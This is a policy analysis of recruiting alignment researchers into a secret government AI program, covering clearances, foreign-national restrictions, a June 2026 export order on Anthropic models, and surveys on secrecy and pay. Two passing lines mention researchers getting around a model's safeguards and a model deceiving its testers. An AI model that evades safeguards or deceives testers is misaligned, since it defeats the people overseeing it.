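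The most relevant case for AI companies is Chris Krebs, a former head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency who had rejected Trump's claims that fraud decided the 2020 election. In April 2025 Trump revoked Krebs's clearance and ordered officials to suspend, pending review, the clearances of people at organizations associated with him, including his employer, the security company SentinelOne. Employees there could lose access because of a colleague's public statements. A similar order against an AI company under state secrecy could immediately stop its alignment team's work.

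At a March 2026 meeting of the government's advisory committee on industrial security, an industry member complained that contractors had still received no formal guidance on the removal of clearances from former intelligence officials who sat on their boards (NISPPAC, 2026). *The Review ODNI Agreed to in 2014 Is Still Not Done* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that GAO made recommendations on clearance revocation in 2014 and that ODNI had not completed them by October 2026.

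Zaid's case shows how little protection the normal procedures offer, and where the limits on revoking access might be. In 2021 he called the Defense Department's hearings the "gold standard of clearance due process", in a comment that Aftergood quoted. Four years later, Trump removed his access without such a hearing. Zaid sued, and in December 2025 a federal judge issued a preliminary order blocking the revocation. Despite *Egan*, courts have more room to consider whether the government punished protected speech or denied a fair procedure than whether it judged a security risk correctly.

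These revocations affected a tiny share of people with clearances, who numbered about 4.2 million in fiscal year 2019 according to Aftergood, and most of the targets were prominent officials or critics. Alignment researchers might still take them seriously, because their job would include telling powerful people that a favored system was unsafe, and a revocation would end both the job and their access to the evidence. Scientists already have a famous precedent in Robert Oppenheimer, who lost his clearance after a 1954 hearing.

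### How British vetting differs

Britain has two main levels of security clearance. Security Check allows regular access to secret material, and Developed Vetting allows frequent, unsupervised access to top secret material. Developed Vetting adds a long interview about the candidate's private life and a detailed check of their finances. As in the United States, an employer has to sponsor the candidate.

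Britain and the United States differ mainly in how they treat foreign nationals. The British government usually expects about five years' residence in the UK for Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, so that there is enough history to investigate. It does not generally require citizenship for Security Check, although the intelligence agencies and many sensitive posts do. A French researcher who has worked in London for six years could therefore qualify for some secret work, while the same person after six years in San Francisco would need American citizenship or a limited access authorization, which is narrow. But the residence rules can also delay clearance for a British citizen who has just returned from several years at an American AI company, and a program could lose recruits this way.

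British staff and contractors can take a refusal to the Security Vetting Appeals Panel after using their organization's internal appeal. Job applicants generally cannot.

### What the records miss about deterrence

The government's Performance Accountability Council writes in its 2026 progress report that many otherwise qualified candidates have given up on government jobs "instead of suffering through the vetting experience", but it gives no count. DCSA does not plan to start surveying people going through the process until December 2027, and that survey would miss anyone who never applied.

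The refusal rate could understate how many researchers a program loses. Suppose a program approaches 100 alignment researchers, all of them citizens. Thirty don't apply because they dislike the secrecy, the drug rules or the government. Another 15 withdraw during the eight-month wait, and officials refuse one of the remaining 55. The official refusal rate would be 1.8 percent, but the program would have lost 46 percent of the people it wanted.

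Agencies could learn more by comparing, month by month, how many people receive conditional offers and how many start work. If most withdrawals came after the sixth month, delay would be the likely cause. If they came when candidates first saw the questionnaire, the intrusive questions or the drug rules would be more likely causes. The council's published reports include neither this comparison nor the timing of withdrawals. They also cover people who were already willing to consider government work, many of them soldiers and career contractors, who may tolerate vetting very differently from a researcher with a standing offer from an AI company.

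## Foreign nationals in alignment research and the access ban of June 2026

Only citizens can hold an American security clearance, so some alignment researchers would be ineligible for a secret program in the United States. The number excluded depends on how many alignment researchers there are, where they work and what citizenship they hold. Outsiders have rough figures for the first two but very little information on citizenship.

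### Counting the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on an online forum, gives the most detailed public count. It lists 67 active organizations that do technical AI safety research, a slightly wider category than alignment, and estimates that they employ the equivalent of 604 full-time researchers. The UK AI Security Institute had the most, with 50. Anthropic had 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had 31. Most of the other researchers work in nonprofits, startups and university groups with fewer than 20 researchers each.

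The post does not sort the organizations by country, but their names allow a rough division. Those based in Britain, mainly the AI Security Institute, DeepMind, Apollo Research, Conjecture, the London Initiative for AI Safety and a group at Cambridge, account for about 134 researchers, more than a fifth of the total. Most of the rest work for American organizations, with small groups in countries such as Canada and China. The division is imprecise because DeepMind has staff in California and Anthropic has staff in London. Still, few people who work in Britain are likely to be American citizens, so about a fifth of the field would probably be ineligible for an American program, even before counting foreign nationals who live in the United States.

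The author estimated each organization's staff by looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then making "an intuitive guess". One reader thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and another was surprised by the low figures for both DeepMind and Anthropic. The author agreed that the method could miss many company employees who work on safety only some of the time. A third reader noticed that the new post gave much higher figures for past years than the author's 2022 version had, which suggested that each count missed people who were included in the next. That reader thought the true 2025 figure might be 50 to 100 percent higher, or about 900 to 1,200. The author attributed part of the revision to a change in method, so this correction may be too large.

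The count of 604 also dates from September 2025, and the author found that the number of researchers had been growing by 21 percent a year. At that rate, there would be about 770 by December 2026, or between 1,150 and 1,550 with the reader's correction.

A separate tally gives a much higher figure for the companies. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of a March column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson (Olson, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*), she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The forum post has 85 researchers at the first three and does not list xAI. Growth over six months cannot explain a gap that large. Olson may have included people who handle abusive users or write policy, since Mentat notes that she left "safety" undefined. But if even half of her 373 do technical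 research, the forum post missed about 100 people at these companies alone.

The companies' share matters because their researchers already work with the most advanced models, and a state that put a company under secrecy would start with those researchers.

### What is known about nationality

Neither tally includes citizenship. The available figures cover AI researchers in general, and most measure birthplace or education rather than nationality. Half of the US AI workforce and two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related programs were born in another country, according to *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI. About 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, and 38 percent of those who published at top conferences had first degrees from China. IFP, a Washington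 think tank, reports that foreign nationals earned more than half of American doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics from 2015 through 2017.

These figures are proxies for the number a secret program would need, which is how many alignment researchers are not citizens today. Many people who were born or educated abroad have since become citizens, and someone with a first degree from a Chinese university may have been American all along. Suppose half of a 100-person team was born abroad and 20 of those 50 people have naturalized. The citizenship rule would then exclude 30 people, not 50. The 20 naturalized citizens would be eligible, though investigators might still ask them difficult questions about relatives abroad, which could delay their clearances or lead to refusal.

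Even the doctoral figures, which do count foreign nationals, show people's status only at graduation. Someone who graduated in 2016 has had a decade to get permanent residence and then citizenship, although waits can be much longer for people born in India or China.

Alignment researchers probably also include a higher share of Britons and Canadians, and a lower share of Chinese citizens, than a typical AI conference, because their organizations are concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and London and recruit heavily through English-speaking networks. This difference would not change how many people the citizenship rule excluded, but it would matter a great deal to a program willing to make exceptions for allies.

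Public data on how many foreign nationals individual companies employ is poor. Anthropic had 219 approvals for H-1B visas, which let employers temporarily hire foreign specialists, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*. That figure can't reliably show what share of its workforce is foreign, because foreign staff can also hold other visas or permanent residence, or work abroad, and some of the 219 may have left. In late October 2026, while preparing to go public, Anthropic told investors that its positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". It did not say how many employees were at risk or report any such action, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026).

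An inexpensive survey could reduce this uncertainty. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, surveyed 254 recent graduates of leading American AI doctoral programs about their citizenship, immigration status and plans to move. A survey of that size would reach about a quarter of the roughly 1,000 alignment researchers.

### The order of June 12

In June 2026 the US government briefly cut off foreign nationals from two of the world's most advanced AI models. On June 12, two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or to Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version available only to selected organizations. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order covered foreign nationals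 inside and outside the United States, "including foreign national Anthropic employees".

The government relied on export controls, which normally govern sales of sensitive goods and technology to other countries. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Officials had long applied the rule in fields such as nuclear physics and aerospace. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the June order novel because it treated an AI model itself as a controlled item. The order also treated using the model over the internet as an export, which the paper calls novel too, although the Commerce Department's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite view of cloud software. A customer with employees in Canada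 sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate trigger was a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find. The company had 90 minutes to comply, a person close to it told the Financial Times, whose report ran in The Irish Times as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

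In a letter on June 26, Lutnick lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for certain trusted organizations and their foreign employees, and for "Anthropic's foreign national employees" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The exemption did not cover Fable 5, so Anthropic's foreign staff could use the less restricted model while the one with stronger safeguards still required a license. On June 30, eighteen days into the order, he withdrew the remaining controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

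### Eighteen days as an experiment

The access ban was a very direct test of how much an AI company relies on foreign staff, but a badly flawed measurement. Economists call such an event a natural experiment, because something outside researchers' control suddenly changes conditions for one group and allows a comparison with another.

The worldwide shutdown happened because Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality within 90 minutes, so it does not prove that the company needed its foreign employees to function. A company that sold nothing to the public could have locked out its foreign staff and kept working, though perhaps slowly.

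The June 26 letter is better evidence of dependence on foreign nationals. In it, officials exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and of organizations that defend critical infrastructure, four days before withdrawing the controls altogether. They could have limited access to citizens at all of these organizations, and the infrastructure operators, at least, would have had experience with such rules. The most likely reason they didn't is that a citizens-only exemption would have left too many teams unable to do the work. Anthropic had also promised to work with the government on standards for the models, which would have been hard to do without some of the people who built them.

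Competitors drew the same conclusion about themselves. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued strongly to the government that leadership in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), which cites a report by The Information. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that if the rule applied to every leading AI company, developing the most advanced models might become illegal, given how many foreigners work on them. Both claims support the idea that AI companies depend heavily on foreign staff, but OpenAI had an interest in making its argument, and Albergotti gave no numbers.

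The episode provides much less evidence about whether researchers would leave. Foreign employees learned within days that officials were negotiating and that the ban might be short, so resigning would have made little sense. It would also have been hard for many, because a worker on an H-1B visa who loses a job has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country, a grace period that the administration has proposed to end. Anthropic's other models remained available, so the excluded staff still had work to do. The order imposed none of the other conditions of a secret program, such as background investigations, limits on publishing or a move to a guarded site.

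There was also no proper comparison group. The most useful comparison would be between a citizens-only alignment team and a mixed team doing the same work. Anthropic wrote in its statement about disabling the models for "customers" and "users", but did not say whether American employees kept internal access. If they did, the company briefly had a citizens-only team, as a secret program would, and its records might show which experiments stopped.

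A secret program would also be stricter than the June order for most foreign employees. The order exempted permanent residents, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*. The article is unreliable on individual employees, but this claim fits the usual deemed-export rule, which treats permanent residents like citizens. Clearance rules do not treat them like citizens, so a foreign researcher with a green card who could keep working throughout June would be ineligible for a cleared post.

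Even a short ban may have lasting effects on trust. Agencies in Lutnick's department had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch days before the ban, people close to the matter told the Financial Times. Comparable OpenAI models faced no restriction. By June 17, Anthropic employees were increasingly convinced that the administration was singling out their company, according to *Anthropic Employees Accuse Trump Administration of Targeting Them* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The New York Times. A foreign researcher considering a government offer now knows that officials can end access in an afternoon, even to a model they approved the week before. It is unknown how many would turn down an offer for that reason.

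### Foreign scientists at the national laboratories

The Energy Department, a likely home for a secret program, has a longer history of restrictions by nationality at its 17 national laboratories. Unlike the June order, its rules target particular countries. By February 2025, the three nuclear weapons laboratories already banned nationals of adversary countries, according to Paul Dabbar, who ran the department's science programs in Trump's first term. He was testifying at a hearing of the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, published as *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025). Dabbar urged senators to consider extending the ban to all 17 laboratories. He also wanted every hire from a country of risk to need an under secretary's approval, which could not be delegated.

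An extension would have little effect on the staff of a classified program, who would have to be citizens anyway, but it would affect the unclassified work around the program. Several proposals for a state AI project rely on such work, in which people without clearances could study less sensitive models and publish their methods. A Chinese alignment researcher already could not join this work at a weapons laboratory, and Dabbar's proposal would bar them from the other laboratories too.

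Senator Martin Heinrich, the committee's senior Democrat, accepted the need for safeguards but warned about their drawbacks. He said that immigrants won 36 percent of the Nobel Prizes awarded to Americans in chemistry, physics and medicine between 1901 and 2023, and that international students earn 60 percent of doctorates in computer science. He added that Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, who worked on the atomic bomb, came from countries at war with the United States.

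The departures Heinrich described were layoffs unrelated to nationality. A week before the hearing, the administration had laid off 1,800 Energy Department employees, including experts with top clearances, and was already trying to bring some of them back. "Why would they want to go back after being treated this way?" he asked. His figures show that the government can lose scarce specialists through its own personnel decisions, but they don't measure how many foreign scientists the security rules have driven away. Counting them would require the laboratories' records of resignations and refused applications, sorted by citizenship, from before and after each rule change.

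### The espionage argument

Supporters of exclusion can cite real cases. At the hearing, the committee's chairman, Mike Lee, said that China had recruited scientists from the laboratories through schemes such as its Thousand Talents Program, and that former department researchers were helping it develop hypersonic missiles and submarines. Dabbar said that Chinese nationals employed at the laboratories had stolen inventions and taken them home. Both also argued that Chinese law compels citizens to give the state information on demand. On this view, even a Chinese researcher entirely loyal to an American employer could be a risk, because the state could threaten the researcher's family.

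These cases show that the danger exists, but not how much greater it is for foreign nationals than for citizens, which determines how much an exclusion rule would help. Suppose a program employs 200 citizens, each with a 0.2 percent chance of passing secrets to a foreign state. The chance of at least one leak is about 33 percent. If the program adds 50 foreign nationals who are each ten times as likely to leak, the chance rises to about 76 percent, and excluding them looks wise. If they are no more likely to leak than the citizens, it rises only to about 39 percent, and the program would be giving up a fifth of its staff for a small reduction in risk. These figures are invented, and neither Lee nor Dabbar offered rates in their opening statements that could replace them.

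Losing alignment researchers creates a danger of its own. A program that excludes 50 people to prevent a theft may have fewer people able to notice that its model is deceiving its testers. A program that excluded only nationals of countries that run large espionage campaigns would keep Britons and Canadians, who probably make up a substantial part of the field. The June order covered them too, even though its stated concern was China, Russia and similar countries.

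Companies have begun to guard against espionage without excluding all foreigners. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and screened off parts of its offices, and Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees, according to Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. Constantin lists a bug in an OpenAI meeting room among the events that drew Silicon Valley's attention to espionage. On October 9, 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026). OpenAI found no sign that anyone had accessed its models' weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, the Chinese outlet Ifeng reported in November.

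That case supports closer monitoring of staff more clearly than it supports a nationality rule. If the charge is true, someone who had passed the company's hiring checks went on to record its leaders. The charge does not establish who was meant to receive the recordings, and a citizen with money troubles or a grievance could plant a recording device just as easily.

Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel argue for assessing each person's risk instead of excluding foreigners as a group (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026, *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*). Such vetting would take time and could still miss a researcher whom a foreign government threatens after the hire, a danger that Anthropic also described to investors. But it would address another threat the company reported, people who apply for jobs under false identities. An investigator who called former colleagues and neighbors might catch an applicant whose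 forged papers would satisfy a citizenship rule.

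## Surveys and job-choice studies on secrecy, pay and military work

No published survey appears to have asked alignment researchers whether they would accept classified work or stay at a company after a government takeover. The nearest recent source is the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which 59 people answered in February 2026 before a summit for leaders in the field. It had no questions about employers. But 43 of the 59 wanted more effort on the danger that people will use AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state, and one commented that this danger was likely to come from the national security world. The respondents were far from a random sample, and one critic replied that they represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking about AI safety.

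Such concern could push a researcher toward a secret program or away from it, so these answers are weak evidence of whether researchers would join. Better evidence comes from people in comparable positions, such as engineers considering Pentagon contracts and scientists choosing between jobs that do and don't allow them to publish.

### Willingness to do military work

For their 2020 CSET report, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, Aiken, Kagan and Page surveyed people with AI skills at American AI companies. They emailed about 4,000 people between March and May 2020 and received 160 replies. Of those who said how they felt about AI projects funded by the Defense Department, 38 percent were positive, nearly 40 percent were neutral and less than a quarter were negative, including 7 percent who were extremely negative.

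The purpose of the work made a large difference. Aiken and colleagues randomly gave each person one of five descriptions of a contract that their employer might bid for. Of those who read about using AI to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86 percent were willing to work on it, compared with 42 percent of those who read about augmented reality headsets for American soldiers in combat. Because assignment was random, the contracts themselves probably explain most of the gap. But only 21 people read the first description and 19 the second, so the gap's exact size is uncertain.

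A recruit to a secret program might not know which kind of contract they were accepting. The most common objection in the survey was discomfort with how the department would use the work, and in a compartmented program an alignment researcher might never learn how agencies used the model. People with strong objections would probably assume that agencies were using it in ways they opposed.

Respondents who felt positive about defense projects often named clearance requirements as a drawback, while only 6 percent of those who felt negative did. Easier clearance rules would therefore mainly attract people who were already inclined to join. To win over the others, a program would have to limit what the government could do with their work. More than 40 percent of all respondents said a stronger commitment to safety and security would make them more willing to take part, and a majority said the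 same of funding only basic research.

Some of the survey's results are encouraging for recruiters. Interesting problems and access to unique resources were the most popular reasons to accept defense work, and a secret program with the most advanced models would offer both. People who had worked on defense projects were also more positive about them. Experience may have reassured them, or people who disliked the military may have avoided such jobs.

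The survey's main weakness is its low response rate. When Aiken and colleagues removed references to national defense from the invitation, about as many people replied. That makes it less likely that the topic drove people away, but those who answered may still differ from those who didn't. The questions also concerned a contract at the person's current employer. Someone willing to work on a Pentagon project there might refuse to move to a guarded site.

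*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) found machine-learning researchers more hostile. The survey went to 3,030 people who had published at two leading AI conferences, and 524 answered at least part of it in September and October 2019. Of these, 58 percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Only 20 percent strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6 percent strongly opposed work on military logistics. Thirty-one percent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organization decided to work on autonomous weapons.

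Trust in the military was also low. Zhang and colleagues asked how far respondents trusted various organizations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Those who did research in the United States gave the American military 0.73, compared with 1.56 from the American public in an earlier survey. Aiken and colleagues found a similar pattern in industry, where only a minority trusted the government or the military to develop AI in the public interest, while more than three-quarters trusted their own employer at least a fair amount. Trust in employers might help a state that kept researchers at their existing company, although some of it would probably disappear once officials gave the orders.

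A third survey, by RAND, falls between these two. It questioned 1,178 software engineers and computer science graduates between December 2020 and April 2021. At least 33 percent of respondents at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI, according to ExecutiveGov (2022), but more than two-thirds of every group surveyed considered cyberattacks a critical threat to the United States. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares the RAND survey with CSET's own and notes that the two sampled different people.

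The surveys differ most on resignation. It was one of the least popular responses to a military contract in CSET's survey, while almost a third of Zhang's respondents said they would resign or threaten to. Part of the difference is that Zhang's survey asked about autonomous weapons, which are much more controversial than the headsets in CSET's. Zhang's respondents were also conference authors from many countries, and academics were more likely than others to reply. For an alignment researcher at an American company, CSET's result is probably the better guide to reactions to an ordinary defense contract, while Zhang's is probably better for a program that might put its models in weapons.

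These answers all date from 2019 to 2021, before AI companies took on major classified work and before the petitions and resignations of 2026. They measure attitudes to military uses, which a secret program might have few of at first. Its defining condition would be secrecy, and other researchers have tried to put a monetary value on that.

### The price of not publishing

The effect of secrecy on pay is hard to see in ordinary salary data, because employers compete hardest for the best scientists and may offer them both high pay and freedom to publish. Suppose a star biologist is offered $120,000 a year by a company that allows publishing and $140,000 by one that doesn't, while an average biologist has similar offers of $80,000 and $100,000. If the star takes the open job and the average biologist takes the closed one, a salary survey would show open jobs paying $20,000 more than closed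 ones, even though each biologist's open offer was $20,000 lower than the closed one.

Comparing offers made to the same person solves this problem, because the person's talent, training and reputation are the same in every offer. The pay that person *i* is offered for job *j* can be written as *a*ᵢ + *b* × openⱼ, where *a*ᵢ is what the person's ability is worth and openⱼ is 1 if the job allows publishing and 0 if it doesn't. Subtracting the closed offer from the open one cancels *a*ᵢ and leaves *b*, which is minus $20,000 in the example.

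The economist Scott Stern applied this method to biologists with several job offers in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). He found that companies that restricted publishing offered more pay, so scientists who chose open jobs were in effect accepting less in order to publish. But companies that allow publishing may also have better equipment or more interesting colleagues, and scientists may be accepting some of the lower pay in exchange for those. The method also covers only people with several offers, and it measures the pay difference that employers have settled on, which may be far from what any particular scientist would demand to give up publishing.

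In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at companies that differed only in their publishing rules. The difference between a person's two answers is the price that person puts on publishing. The answers varied widely, and some scientists seemed to consider publishing a burden. More able scientists asked for more money to give up publishing.

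For *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014), Sauermann and Roach surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for work. Over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give up publishing without extra pay, while some others would not give it up for almost any amount of money. Candidates wanted more pay to give it up if they cared about recognition from peers or contributing to society, attended leading universities, or rated their own ability highly.

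A secret program could therefore fill posts cheaply by hiring people who don't care about publishing, but on average it would probably get weaker researchers. It might also miss the people alignment research most depends on. Many alignment researchers chose the field because they think its results matter to everyone, and Sauermann and Roach found that people with this kind of motive want more pay to give up publishing. The third who would give it up for no extra pay were PhD candidates choosing ordinary industrial jobs, where a company might keep a product secret for a few years. Sauermann and Roach did not ask them about lifelong review of their writing.

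Secrecy can also reduce a researcher's future pay. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compared people whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar people whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology company within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. A young researcher in a secret program would have no such papers to show the next employer. Companies seem to know that publishing attracts researchers. Ahmed's *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research* found that American AI companies publish more when they are recruiting harder, mainly in the fields where they need people.

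But researchers at AI companies have often given up some openness already. People who move permanently from universities to industry write 65 percent fewer papers a year, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need*. They would therefore give up less than a professor would by joining a secret program. Classification would still be more restrictive than company work, because a company researcher who misses publishing can return to a university, while a cleared researcher who returns remains subject to government review.

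Zhang and colleagues' survey suggests which kinds of secrecy researchers would tolerate. Only 22 percent thought that authors must always share a trained model, but 84 percent thought they must always share a general description of their methods. Most would therefore let a program keep its model files secret, but classifying its methods would break a rule that most of them hold. Fifty-nine percent also supported some review before publication, and support was higher among people familiar with AI safety. They were supporting a discussion of ethics within a research institution, which is much milder than government censorship.

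### Pay at AI companies and in government

AI research salaries were far above public pay by mid-2025. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reported that PhDs in corporate research could earn up to $775,000, five times the average professor's salary of $155,000. It also cited reports that Meta was offering some very experienced researchers seven- and eight-figure salaries. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) matched the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census records of their jobs. They found that the top 1 percent of publishing scientists in industry earned $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001.

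The General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar US federal employees, stops just under $200,000. In Britain, pay for civil service grades below senior management generally stops under £100,000. Special pay rules can raise these limits for some specialists.

A researcher who left a $775,000 job at an AI company for a $195,000 job at a federal agency would give up about 75 percent of their pay. AI researchers do accept large discounts, but apparently not often ones that large. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of work by Akcigit and colleagues, people who move from universities to industry earn 63 percent more than similar people who change jobs within academia. Those who stay in academia therefore earn about 39 percent less than they might in industry (1 − 1/1.63 ≈ 0.39), though some never had an industry offer, so not all of this gap reflects a choice to accept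 lower pay. In return for the lower salary, professors get to choose their research and publish it. The federal recruit would take nearly twice the discount and also lose the freedom to publish.

Suppose also that researchers want 20 percent more pay to give up publishing. That figure and the nonprofit salary in the last row are illustrative.

| Researcher and new job | Pay now | Pay needed to accept secrecy | Pay offered | Shortfall |
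|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company researcher joins a federal agency | $775,000 | $930,000 | $195,000 | $735,000 |
| Company researcher stays after the state imposes secrecy | $775,000 | $930,000 | $775,000 | $155,000 |
| Nonprofit researcher joins a federal agency | $200,000 | $240,000 | $195,000 | $45,000 |

For a company researcher who joins an agency, low pay accounts for $580,000 of the annual shortfall and secrecy for $155,000. Hiring people who don't care about publishing would therefore help an agency very little, since they would still lose $580,000 a year. It would help much more at a company under state secrecy, where such people would lose nothing unless the takeover also made their company shares worthless. The nonprofit researcher is the easiest recruit by this measure. An agency would probably find it cheaper to hire from nonprofits and universities than from AI companies, but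 those recruits would have less experience with the most advanced models.

A researcher might accept the job despite a shortfall. Patriotism, curiosity and the chance to influence the program could make up for some of it, and people who have already earned millions may not care much about salary. The table shows how much these motives would have to be worth.

### Fear of investigation

Some eligible people might avoid a state program because they fear the state. The best evidence comes from scientists of Chinese origin after the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in 2018 to stop economic espionage. Many of its targets were academics accused of failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions on federal grant applications. Investigators examined about 150 academic scientists and charged about two dozen, according to *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues,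 2022), a preprint later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (2023). In one prominent case, authorities arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021. His research group dispersed, and prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later. The government stopped using the program's name in early 2022.

Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. Of these scientists, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had received federal grants, 45 percent now wanted to avoid applying for them. Faculty in engineering and computer science were more likely than others to want to avoid applying. Yet 89 percent of all respondents wanted to contribute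 to American leadership in science.

Of the 445 scientists who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84 percent feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, and 66 percent worried that their work with Chinese colleagues would put them under suspicion. Both concerns are relevant to security clearances, whose questionnaire is much more intrusive than a grant application. A naturalized citizen born in China might reasonably decide that it is safer not to apply.

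Xie and colleagues warn that their figures probably exaggerate the effect, because they could not draw a random sample and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. Two similar surveys gave consistent results, but they could share the same bias. Harassment outside work also contributed to the fear, since 83 percent of respondents had been insulted in the previous year. The respondents were also professors, many of whom had to apply for grants because they relied on federal money, whereas an alignment researcher at a company could decline the government's offer.

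### Stated willingness and actual choices

People tend to overstate in surveys how readily they would resign or move to a secret site, because saying so is much easier than doing it. The departures of Chinese-origin scientists allow a rough comparison between intentions and actions. SCCEI, a research center at Stanford University, reports in *Reverse Brain Drain*, its brief on the 2023 study, that 2,621 scientists of Chinese descent left the United States in 2021, up from 900 in 2010. Departures rose by 75 percent after the China Initiative began, although they had been rising before it and China was also offering generous funding. Xie and colleagues describe the number who have returned to China as very small relative to the whole population. Considering leaving was therefore much more common than leaving, though the number who left was still growing.

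Protests at AI companies show a similar gap between objecting and resigning. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze images, but Aiken and colleagues mention only "several" resignations. By comparison, the 31 percent of Zhang's respondents who said they would resign or threaten to looks like a large overstatement, but Google decided not to renew the contract, so most of the signers never had to choose between their jobs and their principles.

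Some scientists may also overstate in surveys how much extra pay they would need to give up publishing, because they know they are supposed to value openness. Publications fall sharply among researchers who move to industry, which suggests that many will give up papers when the money is real.

Quiet avoidance, by contrast, is almost as easy as answering a survey, and nobody notices when a person fails to apply for a grant or ignores a recruiter's email. Applications for National Science Foundation grants fell by 17 percent between 2011 and 2020, but by 28 percent among Asian American scientists, according to Xie and colleagues. Most of that decade came before the China Initiative, so the initiative cannot explain the whole difference. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examines investigations by the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research,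 and finds that scientists who had worked with colleagues in China went on to publish less in the life sciences. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed for the paper were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions.

Surveys would probably exaggerate how many researchers would leave if the state put an existing AI company under secrecy, because staying requires no action. They would probably also exaggerate how many would join an agency that had to recruit from outside. In CSET's survey, 64 percent of respondents said they were willing to work on the contract they had read about, but only 36 percent said they would express interest in working on it. Respondents could give either answer without changing employer, accepting lower pay or waiting eight months for a clearance.

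## Recruiting scientists into secret work in the Second World War

In early 1943 J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist at Berkeley, began recruiting for a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where the Manhattan Project would design the atomic bomb. Bob Seidel points out in *“Military laboratory” evolves into academic outpost* that Oppenheimer could not disclose the purpose or location of the work, or predict how long it would last. Most physicists he wanted were already doing war research. Yet the laboratory opened within months and had almost 4,000 members two years later.

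### What persuaded people to come

Oppenheimer told the scientists he most wanted what the work was for. In *Oppenheimer Replies* (1954), his answer to charges that he was a security risk, he recalled that he had to tell them enough to show that the job could be finished in time to affect the war, because otherwise they could not have justified leaving their other war work. Many had misgivings about living on a military post, more or less until the war ended, with their families unable to move about freely. Nobody could guarantee that the army would leave them free to do the science properly. But almost everyone, he wrote, knew that the bomb might decide the war and that the work would be part of history.

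Recruiters could tell only scientific staff anything about the work, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. They had the most trouble finding technicians and administrators, who had less reason to accept the isolation and restrictions. Junior staff also got worse housing, so not knowing the purpose probably explains only part of the difficulty. Still, a secret AI program could have similar trouble hiring alignment researchers if its recruiters could not tell them what the model does or who will use it.

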